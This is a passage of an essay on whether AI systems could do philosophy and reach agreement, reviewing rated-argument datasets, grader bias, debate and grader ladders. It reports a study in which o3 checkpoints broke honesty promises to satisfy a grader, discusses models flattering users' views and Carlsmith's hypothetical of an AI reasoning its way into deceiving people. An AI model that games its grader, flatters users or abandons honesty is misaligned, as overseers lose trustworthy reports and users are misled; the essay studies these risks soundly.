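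Most of the large initial disagreements ended with all the raters within 0.3 of one another. In one case, raters with opposite views about a critique's conclusion largely agreed on how strong it was, which is just what the method needs. But three disagreements stayed large:

- Raters read one text in different ways, and each continued to find the other reading implausible.
- One position held that only active interference by other people makes someone unfree. The critique compared a person born without legs to a person whose government removed their legs at birth, and found it odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Raters differed over how compelling this was, and their overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78.
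- Another position would have the state make every district match the country's ethnic mix. The critique appealed to people's right to choose where they live. Raters disagreed about whether the position had already taken this into account, with scores from 0.13 to 0.70.

The second disagreement closely resembles those that divide philosophers generally, because it depends on how a case strikes each person. It was also the exception, which supports the claim that people can agree more easily about arguments than about conclusions. But the evidence comes from six people on one project, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have disagreed more. A stronger test would use raters from rival schools who had never worked together.

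Expert ratings are also slow. A short critique takes 5 to 15 minutes to rate. At ten minutes each, 100,000 ratings would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person. Developers who want to train models on this scale would have to use other models as graders.

### Newer results

All the models in that comparison date from 2025 or earlier. The dataset has since grown to 1,461 arguments against 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. Epoch AI reports models' scores on it as a correlation with the experts' ratings. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combine it with two other tests, and METR (2026) used it to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5.

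In November 2026, METR published results from a wider range of tasks. Models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR's staff also judged that none of the AI evaluations that models designed were useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had risen in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). So models are getting better at such work without an automatic check, but they remain weaker at it than at coding.

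Writing good objections is a separate skill from rating them. Drucker and Mahowald had one copy of a model attack a definition with counterexamples and another copy repair it, over thousands of rounds covering 20 concepts. Experts judged many of the counterexamples invalid. Counterexamples are among philosophers' most successful arguments, but a model that learned from invalid ones would give up good definitions.

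### When models learn to please the grader

A grader's consistent preference compounds over training, even if it is slight, whereas random mistakes tend to cancel out over many essays. Suppose half of a model's essays on free will defend compatibilism, and the grader scores these slightly higher than equally good essays against it. If each round of training multiplies the odds of a compatibilist essay by 1.1, the odds will be about 117 to 1 after 50 rounds. The model will seem to have reached a firm conclusion, even though the training introduced no new argument.

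A model can also learn to work out what its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other described the reverse. Both copies then faced coding tasks in which they had to either keep a promise to be honest or break it to finish the task.

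An early version in the run broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so what the model had learned about its grader affected its behaviour much more by the end. On 14 coding tests on topics such as programming style, the models' tendency to side with the grader also rose on average over the run, though the trend varied by test.

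These experiments did not involve philosophy, and models that have had safety training may behave differently. But the problem could be worse in philosophy. Developers can run code written to please a faulty grader and see that it fails, whereas an essay on free will written to please a grader may look exactly like good philosophy.

Developers could adapt the method to philosophy, since it does not require an answer key. They could train one copy of a model on documents describing graders who favour compatibilism, and another on documents describing graders who reject it. If the two copies reached opposite conclusions, we would learn about the graders from their essays, but very little about free will. If they reached the same conclusion, both might still be repeating a mistake from earlier training.

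### When persuasion outruns truth

A grader who rewards whatever convinces her will train models to be convincing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues report four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts chose their issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. The advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length.

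The study measured how far people changed their minds, not whether they ended up closer to the truth. Learning more can be a good reason to change one's mind, so the results do not show that the AI misled anyone. But a large amount of information is hard to check. Suppose one claim in an essay is badly wrong and the grader has time to check only ten claims. She has a 50 per cent chance of finding the mistake if the essay makes 20 claims, but only a 5 per cent chance if it makes 200.

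Cooper and colleagues' rubric gives some protection because it lowers the scores of padded or unclear critiques. It protects less against a critique that makes many relevant, clear and plausible claims, since someone still has to check them.

### Graders that train their successors

*Can AI do philosophy?*, by the blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, describes an "escalating ladder" of graders, one of several remedies he discusses. Human philosophers first grade a generation of models on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. Developers use the grades to train models that are somewhat better than most philosophers. Those models then grade the next generation, and so on.

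The plan assumes that graders at every stage can recognise philosophy better than their own, as people often can. Many readers can see that Derek Parfit was an excellent moral philosopher, though they could not have written his books. But they see this mostly from his arguments and distinctions, and his admirers still disagree about whether he was right. The plan could therefore produce models that argue better and better without getting closer to the truth.

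Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the ideal Kantian might be as good a philosopher as the ideal utilitarian, in which case the ladder could lead to either view. But Bentham's Bulldog replies that people already know things they cannot verify, such as that the universe is more than five minutes old, so good judgment must involve more than consistency, and models may be able to acquire such judgment. This reply is more convincing for beliefs that nearly everyone shares than for the big questions.

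Mistakes could also build up from one generation to the next. If each generation had a 95 per cent chance of passing on sound standards, the chance of those standards surviving ten generations would be only about 60 per cent. In a podcast discussion summarised by the research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse doubts that models can evaluate their successors as well as the plan requires. The discussion also covers the danger that people will select against answers that seem "weird". If Schwitzgebel is right that the truth about the mind must conflict with common sense, graders who penalise strange conclusions would train models to avoid the correct one.

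### Choosing methods by their record

The researcher Carl Shulman has suggested a plan that relies less on graders. Developers would train several highly capable AIs to form beliefs in different ways. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions about cases, while another might prefer simple theories even when they conflict with intuition. The developers would test the AIs on mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the ones that did best philosophical questions.

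The plan assumes that the methods that work best on checkable questions also work best on questions that can't be checked. The rated arguments give this some support, because models that were better overall also tended to be better at judging critiques. The human record is less encouraging, because the mathematical success of Descartes and Leibniz did not make their philosophy any less controversial.

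Even with a perfect set of tests, developers could not choose between methods that differ only on questions nobody can check. Suppose methods A and B both get 80 per cent of forecasts right and method C gets 70 per cent. The developers can reject C. But if A relies on moral intuitions and B does not, and this makes no difference to their forecasts, A and B will score the same however many forecasts the developers collect. The two methods may still give different answers about whether a surgeon may kill one patient to save five. Bentham's Bulldog suggests combining the views of the most successful AIs and relying on what they agree on, but AIs that learned from the same text may share its mistakes.

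Developers could at least test whether a method's success carries over between fields where answers can be checked. They could pick the method that works best in mathematics and physics, then see whether it also works best in economics or history. If it didn't, there would be little reason to trust it in philosophy. Success would be encouraging, though philosophy might still be different.

### Debate between models

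In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, with a reward for the winner. The judge may be unable to check a 100-step argument alone, but the other debater can point out the weakest step, so the judge has to check only that one. The method relies on false claims generally being easier to expose than to defend, so that honest debaters tend to win.

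Researchers can test this on questions with known answers. Cooper and colleagues cite an experiment by Akbir Khan and others (2024) in which debates between more persuasive models led judges to more truthful answers. Persuasive models may therefore be less dangerous when an equally persuasive opponent can reply.

Debate can still fail if the argument is so complicated that neither the judge nor the honest debater can find the mistake. Beth Barnes described this problem of "obfuscated arguments" in 2020. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps and each seems 99 per cent likely to be right. The chance that all are right is about 37 per cent. The honest debater can say that the argument is probably wrong somewhere, but cannot name a step that is more than 1 per cent likely to be wrong. Cooper and colleagues think this problem matters at least as much in philosophy as elsewhere, and they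 included the clarity score partly because of it.

Philosophers also get stuck on short arguments. In a debate about zombies, a good opponent would soon point the judge to the premise that whatever is conceivable is possible. The judge would then have to decide whether to accept it, with no experiment or proof to help. Van Inwagen's ideal agnostics were in much the same position, and he expected them to remain undecided.

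A judge with an opinion about the premise could pick a winner, but the models might then learn to argue from whatever their judge believes. Developers could test for this by giving the same debates to physicalist and dualist judges. If the two groups kept choosing different winners, the rewards would depend on who was judging, and training on them would not bring the models closer to an answer.

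## Which causes would also hold back AI reasoners

Causes of disagreement that lie in the questions themselves will affect any inquirer, including an AI system. An AI system could avoid those that lie in human minds or in the academic profession, unless it picks up the same weaknesses from human text or from the people who train it.

### Premises that an AI can also reject

Premise deniability comes from logic, so it applies to any reasoner. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, describe a simple program that happens to illustrate this. Its first premise is that philosophical zombies are possible. Its second is that if they are, then eliminative materialism, which denies that the mental states people ordinarily talk about exist, is false. The program concludes that eliminative materialism is false. But a program that assumed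 eliminative materialism is true could keep the second premise and conclude that zombies are impossible. There are eight ways to accept or reject the two premises and the conclusion, and the argument rules out only accepting both premises while rejecting the conclusion.

Clay and Ontiveros imagine a larger program that holds hundreds or thousands of claims and works out which sets of them are consistent. An invented example shows how much this might achieve. Twenty yes-or-no claims allow about a million combinations of answers. Suppose that each argument has two premises and a conclusion, drawn at random from these claims and their denials. Each argument rules out an eighth of the combinations, so 100 arguments would leave fewer than two on average, and anyone who followed the logic would have little left to disagree about.

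But real arguments usually introduce new premises. If each of the 100 arguments includes one, an opponent can reject all the new premises and keep any of the million combinations. An AI could make this harder by tracing the consequences of each rejection. For example, it could search the literature for every argument that relies on the step from conceivability to possibility, and show a physicalist what else she would have to give up if she rejected that step. She would still have to judge whether that was too much to give up, and another able reasoner could judge differently.

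Clay and Ontiveros are interested in tools for human philosophers, not in AIs that do philosophy on their own. Their tools would recommend and summarise literature, map the relations between claims, simulate a thinker such as Philippa Foot, translate arguments into formal logic, and reason from large sets of premises. They argue that such tools would help philosophers find alternatives to their views, detect errors and justify their claims. This would make philosophers more likely to believe philosophical truths, or at least to get closer to them, so the field would progress. They compare the likely effect to that of writing, which freed philosophers from relying on memory.

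In 2023, they thought there was a good chance of having the first three kinds of tool within a decade. Philosophers already use general-purpose models for such work. Wiblin (2026) calls ChatGPT "absurdly useful" for analytic philosophy in his introduction to an interview with the philosopher Will MacAskill.

Their argument is weakest where it moves from better reasoning to agreement on the truth. A tool that helps a dualist find objections to physicalism can also help a physicalist answer them, so both may end up with stronger versions of the views they started with. This would continue the "sophisticated disagreement" that Chalmers describes.

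### Missing checks and the risk of a lag

An AI cannot run an experiment to find out whether a surgeon may kill one patient to save five. Kaufman (2026), in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, thinks the history of philosophy makes it obvious that the field will never produce a "pile of truths", with or without AI. One commenter argued that this is a selection effect, since questions that get answered move out of philosophy into new disciplines. The commenter saw no reason in principle why more questions could not leave philosophy, as the question about atoms did.

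The reply, like John Bell's test of quantum mechanics, shows that a missing check may be temporary. AI systems might find checks that humans have missed. Agreement reached that way would support the view that convergence depends on checks, and would not show that greater intelligence can do without them.

Another commenter, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero, suggested that philosophers do accumulate knowledge of which arguments work against which versions of a theory. He expected AI to excel at this because much of the work is trying many combinations of views and objections. Others can often check the results, so AI seems more likely to bring agreement on these results than on which theory is true.

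The computer engineer Wei Dai worries that AI's philosophical ability will lag behind its other abilities. His main reason is that people do not understand what good philosophy is, whereas they understand mathematics well enough to state its rules in logic and set theory. For science they have Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that predicts what comes next using every computer program that could have produced the data so far. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight in the prediction. No computer could carry out the method in full, but it defines precisely what it means to prefer simple theories that fit the evidence.

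In a comment on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), Dai writes that philosophy has nothing remotely like this. He thinks people's better understanding of mathematics and science helps them make faster progress in those fields and make AI better at them.

The post also presents Williamson's opposing view that philosophy is a science, though not a natural one, and differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another. He thinks its methods overlap with theirs and that it advances through small contributions from thousands of people. If he is right, AI systems that can automate the other sciences should be able to automate philosophy too, and many copies could work on different parts of a problem at once. The post's author still thinks Dai is more likely to be right.

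Even where philosophy shares methods with science, it does not get the same feedback. An AI with a false theory of electricity will design circuits that fail, but an AI with a false theory of duty may never discover its mistake. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, makes a similar comparison with forecasting in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026). Nobody can yet check a forecast about the next decade, but developers can grade a model's forecasts of events that have already happened. He thinks such feedback never comes in philosophy, especially in ethics. People can see how opinion changes, but not whether the new consensus is correct.

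Carlsmith nevertheless expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be capable by default of good "human-like philosophy", by which he means the sort that humans would endorse on reflection. An AI that is better than humans at everything must, by definition, be better at this too. But we can't infer from this when AIs will become good at philosophy, and Carlsmith accepts that the timing could matter a great deal.

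Dai is concerned with what happens before then. Replying to *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he asks what happens if AIs become more competent than humans in most areas but remain behind, or distorted, in philosophy. By that time it might be too late to pause. He doubts that current methods can prevent this, for several reasons:

- Human examples and judgments are slow and expensive to collect, and nothing can ultimately confirm that they are right.
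- Human judges may not be reliable once a superhuman system is optimising for their approval.
- Methods that use AI to help people supervise AI have not been impressive so far, and face special difficulties in philosophy.
- An AI may look competent while lacking some important part of human philosophical ability.

Dai and Carlsmith could both be right if AIs do become good at philosophy, but late. METR found that in November 2026 models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits Dai's prediction of a lag, but it does not show whether the gap will last. Dai later noticed one narrow way to avoid the problem, which is that the AIs themselves might realise they are bad at philosophy and understand how dangerous that is.

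### Human limits and human text

McGinn allows that creatures with different minds could know answers that humans cannot reach, and Chalmers suggests that people might build more intelligent successors. Language models have already learned from far more of the philosophical literature than any philosopher could read. Bentham's Bulldog adds that philosophy rarely needs physical experiments, so AI systems could work on it without waiting for laboratories. They might also avoid some human biases, such as neglecting the scale of a problem because it is hard to picture.

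Limits on human concepts may be harder to escape. If McGinn is right that people cannot form the concepts needed to explain consciousness, nobody has written them down, and a model trained only to predict human text would be unlikely to learn them.

AI systems have gone beyond human examples in other fields. Clay and Ontiveros mention AlphaGo Zero, a program that beat an earlier Go champion in 2017 without training on any human games. It improved by playing against itself, which worked because Go has rules that determine who has won, whereas arguments about consciousness do not. If a model came up with a better theory of consciousness than any human has, its training might still steer it away from that theory because the graders found it implausible. The lack of checks therefore makes it harder for an AI to surpass its human teachers.

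In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Wei Dai (2019) gives another reason why human text may not be enough. He divides philosophical reasoning into three parts: proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and changing how one does both as one learns. A model might learn from the written record how to evaluate arguments. But the record contains relatively few examples of people having new ideas, and it does not directly show how a philosopher's thinking changes over years of work.

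Dai compares philosophy to a computer that may revise its answer many times and eventually settles on the right one, without ever indicating that it has finished. Someone could build a copy that matched all the answers so far and still not know whether it would settle on the same final answer. This is a good reason to doubt that a model will reach the same conclusions as human philosophers, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will find the truth, because a model that reasoned differently could do better if human minds are limited.

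Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic and argues from evolution. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, not for finding philosophical truths, but it gave them a general ability to reason. They used it to learn things such as that the external world is real and, plausibly, that it is false that the best outcome is the one with the highest average well-being, as average utilitarianism holds. Developers will aim at something much closer to philosophical competence than what evolution selected for, so the AIs they build should be better philosophers than humans. Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions at about 60 per cent.

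McGinn drew nearly the opposite lesson from evolution's not having selected for philosophy. The optimistic version depends on how much philosophical knowledge humans have, and examples that nearly everyone accepts show at most that some is possible. Bentham's Bulldog also claims to know the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. In this puzzle, an experimenter wakes Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she does not remember the first waking. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Bentham's Bulldog says one third, but some philosophers say one half, so the example will not persuade anyone who doubts that philosophers know the answers to disputed questions.

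Bentham's Bulldog accepts two other limits to the argument. Better reasoning might only make an AI's beliefs more consistent, so a system that began with the wrong intuitions could remain wrong. Models that merely improved on today's would probably be as far from converging on the hard questions as philosophers are, even if they argued better than any human.

An AI might also lack something that humans have. Kaufman argues that beauty, value and obligation presuppose human feelings, which language models do not have. Bentham's Bulldog considers a similar worry, that one may need to be conscious to understand consciousness, or to feel pain to see why it is bad. One reply is that models will pick up many human intuitions from human text. That may help, but models that depend on human intuitions are likely to inherit human mistakes. Another reply is that people could build conscious AIs to do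 the work. But people would need to settle which systems are conscious to know they had succeeded, and philosophers disagree about that too.

### Customers and approval in place of careers

AI models don't need jobs or journal publications, so they have no career reason to object to one another. Copies of a model could divide a big question among themselves and accept each other's results, which philosophers are reluctant to do. The copies would probably agree on the answer to the whole question, but they would tend to make the same mistakes.

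Clay and Ontiveros hope AI will weaken the profession's incentives for human philosophers too. A system linked to the PhilPapers website could show which version of an argument for God's existence philosophers consider strongest, and put people in touch to discuss it. They think this would make prestigious journals less important and help philosophers agree for the right reasons. On their view, if philosophers who are equally able, free of serious bias and in good communication come to agree, they are more likely to have found the truth. But if they all consulted the same model, it could bias them all in the same direction.

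Developers also have less reason to improve a model's philosophy than its programming, because many customers will pay for working code but few will pay for a better theory of free will. That could change if unanswered philosophical questions start to hold up work that customers pay for. The weaker incentive weakens the analogy with evolution, because the analogy depends on developers aiming fairly directly at philosophical competence.

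According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, the AI researcher known as Davidad argues that economic pressure now favours AI that does what people want, because misaligned products do not sell. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as a model deleting their files. But customers cannot easily tell when a model is wrong about free will, and they may prefer a wrong answer that they already believe.

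Suppose that 60 per cent of users are compatibilists, and that each user approves only of essays that defend their own view. A model with no information about its users gets the most approval, 60 per cent, by always defending compatibilism. A model that can predict each user's view gets 100 per cent by defending that view. If developers trained on approval alone, the first model would produce an artificial consensus and the second would preserve the disagreement among its users, whether or not compatibilism is true.

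Some real users want a challenge, and developers can penalise flattery, but penalising flattery does not train a model to identify the correct view.

### When the answer depends on human practice

Some philosophical questions may have no answer that every intelligent being would eventually reach. Carlsmith sees philosophy partly as a way of extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. People broadly know what it means for a salesman to manipulate a customer. An AI that could predict exactly how someone would respond to any wording would need a much more precise concept of manipulation. It could not always settle the matter by asking the person, because it might foresee that one wording of the question would get a yes and another a no.

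Carlsmith also asks whether using pigs in medical experiments is morally acceptable. He doubts there is a single correct way to extend our existing moral practices to this case. People may still want an AI to extend those practices the way they would on reflection, even if they cannot say what that way is. Teaching an AI to do this may be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it physics.

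Carlsmith therefore thinks the main problem is disposition. An AI could know exactly what humans would conclude on reflection and still reason in another way. For example, an AI that began with a commitment to honesty might decide on reflection that this was a mistake and start deceiving people. Carlsmith suggests training models on good examples of people applying their principles to new situations, and letting AIs reflect on their own principles in a secure setting to see what they conclude.

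If Carlsmith's view holds for some questions, greater intelligence will not be enough to bring agreement on them. Two equally able AIs that learned from different cultures could extend the same concept differently without either being mistaken. Carlsmith accepts that humans might also differ in how they would want an AI to reason. Dai thinks this leaves an unattractive choice among imposing one philosophical tradition on everybody, somehow reproducing the whole range of human traditions, and compromising between the two.

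This explanation does not apply to every philosophical question. Bentham's Bulldog points out that whether God exists does not depend on anyone's attitudes, so if an AI failed to answer that question, it would have to be for some other reason.

### How to tell which causes carry over

The table suggests an observation that would count as evidence for each verdict.

| Cause | Does it carry over? | Reason | Observation that would support this |
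|---|---|---|---|
| Premise deniability | Yes | A valid argument does not determine which claim to give up | Able AIs with different training reject different premises, even after long debate |
| Missing checks | Yes, until someone finds a check | Intelligence alone does not supply a test | AIs soon agree where tests exist and stay divided where they do not |
| Limited memory and attention | Mostly no | AIs can compare far more arguments | AIs find errors that specialists missed and then acknowledge |
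| Limited human concepts | Unclear | Human text may pass on the limit, but further training may overcome it | If it does carry over, AIs with little human philosophy in their training do no better on consciousness |
| Career incentives | No | Models need no jobs or publications | Models report that an argument works as readily as they object to it |
| Customers' approval | A new cause | Training can reward agreeable answers | A model's conclusions change with what it knows about the user's views |
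| No answer independent of human practice | Yes, on some questions | There is nothing for all reasoners to converge on | AIs from different traditions keep disagreeing although neither can find an error |

Persistent disagreement between capable AIs would fit several of these explanations. If AIs trained on one moral tradition all reached one conclusion and AIs trained on another all reached a different one, we would know that training made the difference, but not whether one group was wrong or the question had no right answer.

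Agreement among AI reasoners would also be hard to interpret. A commenter on Dai's 2019 essay proposed building successively better models of philosophical reasoning and checking whether they kept agreeing with one another and with careful human reasoning. Dai replied that they might all fail on a class of problems that nobody had thought to test.

### Disagreements about facts and about philosophy

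Researchers could investigate several of these disputes empirically. Dai and the defenders of Williamson's view disagree about whether progress in mathematics and science will bring similar progress in philosophy. Researchers can track this by testing each new model in all three subjects, though they will have to rely on human ratings for philosophy. To test whether AI tools help philosophers agree, they could give a tool to a randomly chosen half of a group of philosophers and survey the whole group beforehand and again a year later. If they also gave some of the philosophers a tool based on a different model, they could see whether people were moving towards a shared view or merely towards the view of whichever model they used.

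Other disputes are about what philosophy is. Kaufman thinks it resembles literature more than science, so it matters who has an idea and how they express it. Clay and Ontiveros judge progress mainly by whether philosophers' beliefs are true. A commenter on Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) suggests that there may be no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences. Dai replies that he has considered this too and wishes more people would study it.

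If ten AIs with very different training all came to accept consequentialism, these differences would affect how people interpreted the result. Bentham's Bulldog would take it as evidence that the AIs were tracking the truth. Someone who shares Carlsmith's doubts could reply that they had all absorbed the same human ways of extending moral concepts. Dai could say that nobody understands good philosophy well enough to know whether the AIs had done it. On Kaufman's view, even a correct answer would leave out much of the value of philosophy, which lies in people thinking through such questions with one another.
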